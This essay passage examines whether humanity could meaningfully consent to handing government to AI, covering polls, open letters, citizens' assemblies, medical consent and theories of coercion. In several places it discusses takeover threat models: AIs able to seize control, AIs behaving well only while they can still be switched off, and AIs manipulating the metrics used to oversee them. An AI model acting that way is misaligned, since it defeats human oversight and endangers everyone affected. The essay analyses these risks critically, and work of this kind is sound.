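No electorate has voted on a handover. The closest things to a public answer are two open letters and some poll questions. Most of the questions are about slowing AI down, and only a few are about letting it rule.

### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, which would end only if scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and if the plan also had "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive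 tasks. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a papal adviser on AI. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories, or about six in every million people worldwide.

Unlike Bentham's Bulldog's six conditions for a handover, the Statement makes public agreement a condition of going ahead. It also puts the burden of proof on the developers, because the ban would stay in place if the public said nothing. But it doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a share would be "strong", or who would measure it. The public would also not be agreeing to a handover. The signatories want a superintelligence that people can control, and a system to which people had given up control would seem to fail the Statement's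 first condition however popular it was.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that by the next day 1,224 people had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

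These signatories know the technology well, but they are a self-selected group who have careers, and often shares, in it, and they don't represent anyone else. They ask only for the ability to slow development, not for a slowdown. The letter matters for consent mainly because asking several billion people anything takes years, and there may not be time unless the pace of development can be controlled.

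### Polls on superintelligence and on AI in general

With the Statement, the institute released an online poll of 2,000 US adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm weighted the sample to match the population and gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It said that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. 64% then opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions. About half of these (30% of the whole sample) said that nobody should ever develop it, and the others wanted proof of safety and control first.

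The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), also reports that 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went too far when he concluded from the last figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of the sample as accepting the development of superhuman AI under current conditions, and another 16% as ambiguous.

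One item in the poll, the replacement of human decision-making, comes close to a handover. Among respondents, 65% rated it a good reason not to build superhuman AI, almost the same share as for human extinction (66%). But 58% also thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Many of them may want the medical benefits without giving up human government, and Bostrom's case against delay depends on that combination.

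Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a short quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favorable, with 46% supporting unrestricted development. So it is hard to predict from this poll how a better-informed public would answer.

Pollsters in 2026 have mostly asked about AI in general. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers,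 but respondents didn't have to choose between the two goals. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 US adults, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Americans are only about 4% of humanity. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint survey in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint survey, people judge invented policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. In general, people preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. The policies concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and none of them would have handed a government over to AI.

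### Polls on AI rule

The most direct question about AI government comes from a survey of 1,496 likely US voters under 40, which the polling company Rasmussen Reports ran with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording. Interviewers first said that AI had advanced significantly, that some people wanted it to have more influence, and that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians. They then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, the voter would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. 41% supported the proposal, 49% opposed it, and 10% were unsure.

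This is the third rung of the ladder, and support from four in ten respondents is surprisingly high. But the question opens by criticising the people who would lose power and gives no reason to keep them. Even so, opponents outnumbered supporters, with 34% strongly opposed and 20% strongly in favour. Support was lower for an AI that would determine individual rights (36%) and for one that would control the world's largest militaries (35%), although the military question gave reducing war deaths as the purpose.

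The effect of a question's wording is easier to see when the same people answer both versions. The nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project runs a series of online surveys called Global Dialogues. In Round 9, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. When asked how they would most like community decisions to be made, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided.

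One question is about representatives and the other about a community, and the second offered several options. The main difference, however, is probably the one in Mohr's case, between trusting the surgeon's judgement and letting him decide. Other answers from Round 9 support this. 65.8% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even assuming it would decide more accurately than humans. The reason widely accepted in every demographic group was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a similar preference on the much smaller matter of reading medical scans. Even if AI had proved more accurate, 81% of Americans would want a human involved as well, and 3% would rely on the AI alone.

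The best-known figure from the Global Dialogues is that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. It comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven rounds and more than 6,000 people. A person who trusts neither very much can still rank the chatbot higher. The project's review of the year, *Democracy and AI*, attaches the 58% to a different statement, that AI could make better decisions than local representatives, but CleanTechnica (2026) quotes the project's report as giving 37% for that kind of statement. The 37% figure is almost certainly the right one, because Round 9 produced nearly the same result.

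The participants are also unusual. The project recruits them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research. In Round 9, two-thirds were under 35 and all had reliable internet access. The Index calls its sample globally representative, but the post on Round 9 says more carefully that the survey is not a nationally representative poll.

Voters have had one or two chances to act on such opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contrasts a survey in which 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country with mayoral elections in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people. A candidate who promised to let AI govern got about 4,000 votes there in 2018, but in 2022 the "AI mayor" got 516. Fringe candidates lose for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of what voters think about AI, but it shows that support in a survey can be much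 higher than support in an election.

There is even less evidence on the fourth rung, the end of humankind. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample whether AI should replace humanity. The closest attempt is an open online questionnaire that accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The first 14,866 respondents said who should be in control if superintelligence arrived, and chose among twelve futures (Tegmark 2017, *Superintelligence survey*). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) summarises these futures, including "Descendants", in which AIs replace humans but allow them a graceful exit, so that people come to see the machines as worthy children. This is very close to Moravec's proposal. But anyone who found the questionnaire could take part, so the answers show what people drawn to a book about AI thought in 2017.

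### Why an answer to a pollster is not consent

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK", and added that the institute had asked 2,000 Americans. A sample that size is large enough to estimate public opinion, with each respondent representing more than 100,000 other adults, but the respondents can't give permission on behalf of those adults. If a random sample of a town agreed to take a drug, a doctor would know roughly how many of the other residents would agree, but would not have permission to treat any of them.

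Even the people sampled in a poll have not really consented. Someone who tells an interviewer that she "somewhat supports" AI government hasn't authorised anybody to set one up, and she would be astonished if a government acted on her answer. No promise has been made by her or to her, and she can change her answer later without telling the pollster. Consent can also be withdrawn, but until then others may rely on it, whereas nobody may rely on an answer to a poll.

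Respondents also had very little to go on. Rasmussen's voters heard three sentences before answering a question about the future of Congress, and 44% of the people in the Bryson Gillette poll had used AI tools minimally or never. People would certainly have to know more than this to give consent, though exactly what they would have to know is a large subject in itself.

For the same reasons, the 64% who opposed superhuman AI have not vetoed it. Polls are useful as forecasts, and on present evidence a handover would fall far short of any demanding threshold of approval. It would lose a vote even among young American voters who had just heard a complaint about politicians.

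### How the world could be asked

In an exchange with a reader, Häggström argued that ordinary people should at least give permission before anyone takes such a risk with their lives. The reader agreed that asking would be good, but warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted, and thought it highly unlikely that anyone would hold one.

A world vote on a handover would need a question specifying which rung is at stake, a list of everyone entitled to answer, a secret ballot, a count that the losing side could check, and an authority willing and able to honour a "no". Voters would also need comparable information in a great many languages. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, which the agency calls one of the broadest of its kind, covered 21 countries and used 36 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

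Organisers have already held smaller discussions across borders. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen partly by lottery study a question, hear from experts, talk it over and make recommendations.

| Procedure | Size | How people came to take part | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Views on Climate and Energy, 2015 | About 10,000 people in 76 countries, for one day | Local organisers picked groups of around 100 to reflect their populations | Advice to UN climate negotiators |
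| Global Assembly on the climate crisis, 2021 | 100 people, for 68 hours online | A lottery of places weighted by population, then a lottery among local recruits | Advice to the COP26 climate summit |
| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | More than 6,000 people in 32 countries | Survey firms drew samples in each country | Advice to the company |
| World referendum on a handover (never held) | About 5.9 billion adults | Everyone eligible | Binding, if governments and developers agreed beforehand |

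Unlike polls, assemblies give members time to learn and the chance to change their minds after hearing someone who disagrees. But they are small. If one person in a hundred held some minority view, an assembly of 100 drawn purely at random would have a 37% chance of including nobody who held it (0.99 to the power of 100). An assembly of 10,000 would almost certainly include some who did, but it would be too large to talk as one group. No government or company had to follow the recommendations of any of the three assemblies. An assembly could only advise on consent too, because its members have no more power than Mohr to waive other people's claims.

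Organisers might use AI to consult more people. Participants at a Cooperative AI Foundation workshop heard about a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people worldwide and asked follow-up questions. Others at the workshop objected that the moderator has real power over the result, because it chooses what to ask, what to remember and how to report it. This problem, which is technical on most subjects, would be more serious in a consultation about handing power to AI, because the interviewer would be something close to a candidate for that power.

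Ireland used a citizens' assembly to help shape a question that voters then decided. In 2016 and 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair studied the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, and in May 2018 voters approved the change by 66% to 34%. A worldwide procedure for consenting to a handover could follow the same order, with a large assembly writing the question and the public information, and perhaps proposing the threshold for approval.

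The vote itself would be harder to copy. India's 2024 general election, the largest ever held, had about 970 million registered voters and took six weeks. A world electorate would be six times as large. China, India and the United States, which together have nearly two-fifths of the world's people, have never held a national referendum, and no world body has the power to call a referendum. The United Nations organised East Timor's 1999 independence vote, which had about 450,000 voters, but only after Indonesia agreed.

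Even a perfectly organised worldwide vote on a handover would depend partly on governments that do not hold honest votes. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, classed 59 of 195 countries as not free in its 2025 report. Roughly two-fifths of humanity live in those countries, and their governments could misreport more than two billion votes. In 2002, Iraq's government announced that every eligible voter had turned out and voted for Saddam Hussein. If turnout were even and the unfree countries all reported complete approval of a handover, a simple majority worldwide would need the support of only one in six voters elsewhere, and a 90% majority would need five in six. If they all reported complete refusal, worldwide approval could not exceed 60%.

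Leaving those countries out would deny a say to the people who already have the least. Independent pollsters could try to reach them privately, but Democracy Without Borders, writing about a 2026 survey of how people see their own democracies, cautions that favourable answers from countries with restricted media may reflect what the state has told its citizens. An honest count there would need outside observers, free campaigning and protection for people who voted against their government's wishes. These governments do not allow such conditions in their own elections, and they would have to allow them for a question about who should rule.

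## Being informed about a change without precedent

Even an honest vote in every country would not be consent if the voters didn't know what they were agreeing to. Medicine has the most developed rules about what people need to know before they consent. In 1979 a US government commission published the Belmont Report, which divides informed consent to research into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Under federal rules, researchers must give volunteers much the same information as a surgeon must give a patient.

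Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. In 2001 the cancer specialist Steven Joffe and colleagues published a survey of 207 patients who had joined cancer trials in Boston. Nine in ten were satisfied with the consent process, but 63% did not recognise that taking part might add to their risks, and 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven. Besides a consent form, these patients had a doctor to question and a strong reason to pay attention, both of which voters in a world referendum would probably lack.

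US rules also require researchers, where relevant, to tell volunteers that a treatment may carry risks that are "currently unforeseeable". A person can therefore consent to something without knowing everything it might do to her.

### The London drug trial

On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, six healthy men received a new antibody called TGN1412, and two others received a placebo. The antibody activates T cells, which direct much of the immune system. Nobody had taken it before, but monkeys had tolerated doses 500 times as high. Within about 90 minutes all six men were ill. Their immune systems released a flood of signalling proteins, and their organs began to fail. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

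The British medicines regulator concluded that the drug had probably acted on humans in a way nobody had predicted. The men's consent could still be valid, because they knew that the drug was new to humans and that the experiment was limited to eight people, who would each receive one infusion in a building with an intensive care unit. At worst, people who had agreed to take part would die.

Staff infused the men about ten minutes apart, which left too little time to see how one man reacted before they treated the next. An expert group that the government set up afterwards recommended longer intervals in such trials. Volunteers' consent to take an unknown drug does not cover careless testing of it.

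Some steps towards AI rule could have limits like those of the trial. A city might let an AI system run its planning office for five years, with the old staff ready to return. Such limits are harder to set at the second rung of the ladder, where AIs could take over if they chose. At the fourth rung, nobody would be left to treat the injured.

Scientists later found that a class of T cells in the test monkeys lacks the receptor that the antibody attaches to, so the animals could not have the reaction that nearly killed the men. Bentham's Bulldog wants to see a record of low-stakes decisions before a handover, but that record could mislead people in the same way, because an AI that people can still switch off may behave well for reasons that disappear once they can't.

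### Whether unpredictability rules out consent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that no consent form could be good enough. On the interview show Triggernometry (2026), he said of the world's eight billion people: "They cannot consent because they don't know what's going to happen." He added that they might end up as happy pets or as abused ones. They cannot know, he argues, because people can neither predict what a superintelligence will do nor understand how it works.

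*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof applies, at most, to someone who predicts every decision without help. A weak student can predict that her teacher will mark "2 + 2 = 5" as wrong. People can also predict a decision because somebody has told them about it. If an AI government published its budget in December, any reader could predict January's spending without being able to write a budget. The prediction would depend on the government's honesty, however intelligent it was. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions about such systems that are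 better than chance.

The claim about understanding is probably true, but an explanation matters less when there is a long record to rely on. Pharmacologists still disagree about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain, and patients take it anyway because it has such a record. A first handover would have no record, so an explanation would be important.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from unpredictable decisions to an unknown result. In Yampolskiy's own example, he cannot say which moves a much stronger chess program will make against him, but he can say that he will lose. Someone deciding whether to bet on the game needs to know only the result. AI theorists call this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. As an agent becomes more intelligent, observers become less sure of its next action and more sure of where its actions will lead. Yampolskiy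 also quotes Bostrom's reply to Vinge, who had described the future beyond superintelligence as unknowable. Bostrom thought that people could predict a good deal of it if they knew the superintelligence's values, since it would be able to make the world fit them.

In chess, however, the rules define winning, and everyone knows that the program is built to win. Yampolskiy's best point is that nobody knows what a modern AI system's goals are. Developers train these systems instead of writing their goals line by line, he told Triggernometry, and then study them as biologists would study a new species on an island. If that is still true when a handover is proposed, people will not know their successors' goals, which is what they most need to know before consenting.

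People who don't know a superintelligence's goals also can't be sure of Yampolskiy's prediction that it would kill everyone if uncontrolled. He would answer that systems with very different goals could still have a reason to remove humans, for example to stop them building a rival superintelligence. That is a serious argument, but if it is right, people can predict enough about the outcome to refuse.

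*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later. Yampolskiy also holds that partial safety is impossible when human existence is at stake. But anyone who accepts a general anaesthetic accepts partial safety, and a person might reasonably accept it here for herself.

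The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill give the best reason to reject the premise that consent requires knowing what will happen. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they argue that fully informed consent is impossible, since there is no end to the true things one could say about any operation, and that it is also unnecessary. On their account, a person consents in order to waive particular claims. Anna Mohr had a claim that nobody should cut into her ears, and she had to understand enough to waive it for one of them. The people who ask for consent must not deceive or coerce, and they must speak honestly and in terms their listeners can follow. A government that offers a treaty in a misleading translation fails to do this.

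On this view the volunteers of 2006 could consent, and so in principle could voters facing an uncertain handover. But Manson and O'Neill's account raises a different difficulty. Mohr waived one claim, whereas a voter who accepts AI rule at the third rung waives her claims against laws that nobody has written yet, on subjects that may not exist yet. She does something similar when she elects a parliament, but another election is due within a few years.

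### Outcomes, gambles and procedures

How much a person must know depends on what she is agreeing to.

| What she agrees to | What she must know | A medical example | What a handover might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | What will happen | Having a tooth out | "AIs will govern, and everyone will be better off" |
| A gamble | The possible results and their odds | Surgery that kills one patient in fifty | "A 95% chance of long, rich lives and a 5% chance of extinction" |
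| A procedure | How others will decide, and what can stop them | A trial that assigns treatments by lot | "AIs will take over one ministry at a time, with a vote every five years" |

Yampolskiy is right that nobody could honestly promise how a handover would turn out. A campaign that promised prosperity under AI rule would be asking voters to agree to something it had no power to deliver, so their votes would not be informed.

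Approving a procedure requires much less knowledge of the future than approving an outcome. People who ratify a constitution don't know what laws it will produce. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, worked on a similar problem for machines. According to their "Vinge's Principle", which Yampolskiy discusses, an agent that designs a cleverer agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Voters could likewise approve a system of AI government without knowing exactly what it would decide. They would still need good reason to believe that the vote in the fifth year would take place and that the AIs would obey it.

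### When experts disagree about the odds

Suppose a government asks a 45-year-old woman to approve AI rule. Without it, she expects to live another 40 years. If it goes well, she thinks the rest of her life would be worth as much to her as 50 years of her present life. That figure accounts for better medicine, more money, and her dislike of losing self-government. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. By the reasoning of Bostrom's simplest model, she should accept if the chance of disaster is below 20%, because 80% of 50 years is 40.

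In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. On that forecast, accepting is worth 47.5 years to her, so she should agree. In April 2026 Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely and that an uncontrolled one would kill everybody. He allows that people might survive as pets, so 99% is only a round figure for the risk he describes. She should refuse if she uses that figure, because accepting is then worth half a year.

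Even if she hoped to live Bostrom's 1,400 years, and so accepted his risk limit of about 97%, she would still agree if she believed the survey's forecast and refuse if she believed Yampolskiy's.

She could average the two forecasts, weighting each by how much she believes it. If she thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that Yampolskiy is right, the average risk rises above 20% and she should refuse. Her answer therefore depends on how much she trusts one computer scientist over the survey median. She has no good way to judge that, and AI researchers have not settled it themselves. Neither forecast is about a careful, voluntary handover. Grace and colleagues asked about advanced AI in general, and the risk from a well-tested successor might be lower.

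Forecasts of timing also affect what she can expect if she refuses. The host of Triggernometry quoted a prediction market that gave OpenAI a 52% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human intellectual work, by 2030. Yampolskiy called that date somewhat conservative. The median date for a similar milestone in the 2023 survey was 2047. If the early dates are right, refusing may not keep the present world going for long. Suppose refusing leaves her with a 30% chance of dying at once because someone else builds an uncontrolled AI. Refusing is then worth only 28 years, and she should accept a handover with any risk below 44%. The early date alone doesn't justify the 30%, and people who want her to agree have a motive to exaggerate that risk.

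Disagreement among experts doesn't normally make consent impossible. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that honest disagreement among specialists about which treatment is better makes a randomised trial ethical. The trial then reduces the disagreement, and doctors can stop it early if one group does badly. A handover would have no comparison group and might be impossible to stop. Anyone asking for consent would at least have to disclose the range of forecasts, just as a surgeon would deceive a patient by mentioning only a 5% estimate of the risk while knowing that a colleague had put it at 99%.

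### Changes that people cannot value in advance

Even if the odds were agreed, the woman would still be guessing at one of her numbers, the 50 years. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes can't know what an outcome would be worth to them until they have lived through it. Somebody who has never seen colour can't imagine red from a description. Some experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's best-known example is an irreversible offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that they love it and that no human can understand why. You can't compare the two lives by imagining them, and if you accept, you will judge the result with a vampire's tastes.

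The same could be true of life under AI rule. People know roughly what having more money would be like, but nobody knows what it would be like to live in a society where no human decision about public affairs matters. After twenty years the woman might think of self-government as a chore her generation was lucky to escape. It isn't clear that this would show she was right to agree, because she would be judging by different values from those she held when she agreed.

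Paul answers that people can choose such an experience for the sake of discovery. A couple can decide to have a child to find out what parenthood is like and who they will become, even though they can't predict whether they will enjoy it. This makes sense for somebody risking mainly her own future, but it is a poor reason for changing her neighbours' lives, and at the fourth rung no human would remain to make the discovery.

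Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied to Paul in 2015 that people can form sensible expectations about experiences they haven't had. Someone considering parenthood can ask parents, read research on their wellbeing and notice how people like herself have fared. This is probably the best general reply to Paul, and most people do something like it. Learning from others also worked for TGN1412. When researchers later gave the antibody to new volunteers, starting at about a thousandth of the London dose, they knew what had happened to the first six men.

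No one can describe a handover from experience, because no society has gone through one. Pilot schemes could provide some witnesses. If a small country chose AI rule and kept the right to leave, its citizens could report on it after ten years. But they would be describing life under AIs that still had to reckon with the rest of the world, and their own values might have changed, perhaps under the AIs' influence. The committee in Kokotajlo's scenario, won over in every argument, would presumably have recommended its AI highly.

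Paul also accepts that people can reject some things without trying them, such as being eaten by a shark. Similarly, someone who believes that people ought to govern themselves doesn't need to know how AI rule would feel to refuse it. She may be wrong about what matters, but her refusal can be well informed even when her neighbour's agreement is partly a guess.

### Judging a successor's wisdom

Most proposals ask people to accept AI rule because the AIs would be wiser, and anyone who agrees for that reason needs evidence that it is true. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse asked Bentham's Bulldog whether people could tell if an AI were superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to assess philosophy beyond one's own level. A beginner can tell that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess because he keeps winning, but philosophy has no comparable measure of success. If people reject every AI whose moral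 conclusions seem weird to them, they will end up with AIs that agree with them but aren't necessarily wise, and they might lock in the moral errors of their own time.

Patients rely on other surgeons to assess a surgeon's skill because they can't judge it themselves. For a successor far beyond human ability, only other AIs could make that assessment. Forethought's discussion covers two ways to use them. In one, AIs design the tests for philosophical ability that the next AIs must pass. Moorhouse doubts that this sort of recursive self-evaluation works as well as it needs to, and the risk of error does grow with each round. If each round of testing has a 95% chance of being sound, a chain of ten has only about a 60% chance of being sound throughout. In the other, AIs are trained on different principles for weighing arguments to see whether they reach the same conclusions. Agreement would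 be some evidence that the conclusions are right, but weaker evidence than it appears if all the AIs had learned from the same human writing.

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He distinguishes two reasons why people might fail to understand a decision. One is opacity, where the reasoning is hidden. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicted reoffending, although its maker treated the workings as a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem. The other is incomprehensibility, where people could see all the reasoning and still not be able to follow it. Rost expects this from a superintelligence,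 because its advantage would come from kinds of thinking that humans can't do.

That seems too quick. A mathematician can often follow a proof she could never have found, and an AI might judge better mainly because it remembers more, works faster and doesn't get tired. It could then set out its reasons in steps a patient reader could check. Rost concedes that his verdict on legitimacy would change considerably if the problem turned out to be opacity.

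Rost also considers whether people could do without reasons and judge an AI government by its results, as they judge central banks. A parliament can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint somebody else. Rost thinks this breaks down when the gap in ability between people and the AI is very large. The AI's policies might change so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them. It could also anticipate and shape the statistics used to judge it. And people would need the ability they lack to know whether those statistics measured what matters. He argues that these checks would all fail together, whereas a parliament's checks on a central bank can make up for one another.

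One objection to Rost is that he took his standards from democratic theory, and that an entity far cleverer than its subjects was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This doesn't show that any superintelligent ruler could pass. But the objection has less force when the question is consent, because even a voter who doesn't care about democratic theory needs some way to tell a wise successor from a persuasive one.

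Rost's argument is also weaker for simple results than for complicated ones. People can tell whether their homes flood and whether their children survive, and an AI would have to deceive them on an enormous scale to hide it. Rost suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes. A few years of results in flood defence or hospital waiting times might give voters good enough grounds to agree. But Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs to direct most of the cosmos and to correct moral errors that people don't recognise, and voters could not check those decisions by looking at the results.

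## Choosing freely when refusing is costly

A voter could fully understand a handover and still agree to it only because she feared what would happen if she refused. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues say one of the main reasons people might give AI systems enough power to take over is that the alternative might be worse. They suggest that if a race towards superintelligence were about to turn into a third world war, putting AIs in charge of diplomacy and military strategy might be the best remaining option. They also expect most leaders to hand over this power too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits.

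An arms race is partly like a surgeon who locks the clinic door until Anna Mohr signs the consent form, and partly like the illness that makes her want the operation.

### Promises made from fear

Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear can still be binding. In *Part I* of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that where there is no government, a captive who promises his enemy a ransom in exchange for his life must pay it after his release, because each side gets something from the bargain. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep to it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Even under a government, a man who promises money to a thief owes it until the law releases him.

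Later in the book, Hobbes argues that if fear made promises void, nobody would have a duty to obey any government, because people either set up governments because they fear one another or submit to a conqueror because they fear him. People who gave power to AIs to prevent a war would be acting from fear of one another, which for Hobbes is an ordinary way for a legitimate state to begin.

He makes an exception for promises not to defend oneself against violence, which are always void because nobody could hope to gain anything by making them. People who had accepted AI rule would therefore keep the right to resist AIs that came to kill or imprison them. But that right wouldn't be much use by the second rung of the ladder, because the AIs could overpower them.

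The weak point in Hobbes's argument is the ransom. He says that the captive receives his life in return for the money, but the captive had his life before the enemy threatened to take it. Hobbes can count it as a benefit only because he thinks that without government everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. Anyone who rejects that premise will think that the enemy is selling the man his own property. (Modern treaty law also parts company with Hobbes when one state threatens another with force.)

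### What a person has a right to expect

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing each proposal with a baseline, meaning how things would go without it. A threat leaves a person who refuses worse off than the baseline, and an offer leaves a person who accepts better off. The baseline could be either what normally happens or what ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave has a right to.

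Alan Wertheimer made the moral baseline central in his book *Coercion* (1987). *Cause for coercion*, a paper on pandemic policy, reduces his test to two conditions. The person must have no reasonable choice except to comply, and refusing must leave her worse off than she ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed that other baselines are useful, depending on what is at issue.

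A robbery meets both conditions. The victim can't reasonably choose to be shot, and she has a right to keep both her wallet and her life. A patient with a tumour has no reasonable alternative to surgery either, but if she refuses, her surgeon leaves her no worse off than he found her, so he hasn't coerced her, however frightened she is. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* defends the same view of desperate patients who join a medical trial because no treatment exists for their disease. Their choice can be voluntary even though they strongly wish they didn't have to make it.

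A drowning swimmer is a harder case. A man in a boat offers to pull her out if she signs over everything she owns. If he has a duty to rescue her, his proposal is a threat, because refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be. If he has no such duty, it is only a cruel offer. *Coercive Wage Offers* describes a long dispute about whether offers can coerce. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought they could. He imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving operation if her mother becomes his mistress, and he thought the millionaire was coercing the mother even though his offer gave her more options.

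Judges have dealt with this problem by separating the rescue from its price. In 1903 an English court heard about a ship that had dragged her anchor in a storm and was drifting towards another vessel. A tug's master had demanded £1,000 "or no rope", and the ship's captain had agreed. Although nobody doubted that the captain had wanted the rope, the court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200.

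This approach would suit a handover that its sponsors tied to something people badly needed. Suppose a company had cures designed by AI and released them only in countries that accepted AI rule. Dying patients would vote for AI rule, and nobody should blame them. But if doctors could use the cures without a transfer of power, the patients would have agreed only to the medicine, and AI rule would correspond to the £1,000.

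### The people who helped to make the danger

A general who promises to start a war unless voters accept his AIs is threatening them, as the robber does. An adviser who says that a rival country will win the race unless voters accept AI rule is only predicting, as a surgeon does when he explains what a tumour will do. If the prediction is honest, a voter's agreement could be as valid as a patient's. The case that Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe looks like the adviser's.

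The comparison is less comfortable if the adviser's own employer helped start the race. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* raises this question about companies that spent years building ever more powerful systems and now warn the public about them. Suppose Mohr's surgeon had carelessly infected her ear. She would have the same reasons to accept the operation, and her consent could be valid. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson distinguishes accounts of coercion that look at how the victim's situation changes from accounts that look at the coercer. If we look only at Mohr's situation as she decides, it may not matter who infected her. But it matters a lot on Wertheimer's baseline, because the surgeon now owes her a cure. If he refused to operate unless she paid him, he would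 be threatening to leave her worse off than she has a right to be.

Under the 1989 Salvage Convention, a rescuer at sea can lose some or all of the reward if the rescuer's own fault made the rescue necessary. By the same reasoning, a company that helped cause an AI emergency would have a duty to help end it and could not fairly ask for power in return.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that several others can build powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company can pull them towards safer habits, so the danger is smaller than it would have been without Anthropic. If he is right, his company is more like a rescuer than like someone who caused the danger. But he also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Nobody can rerun the last six years without Anthropic to see which effect was larger.

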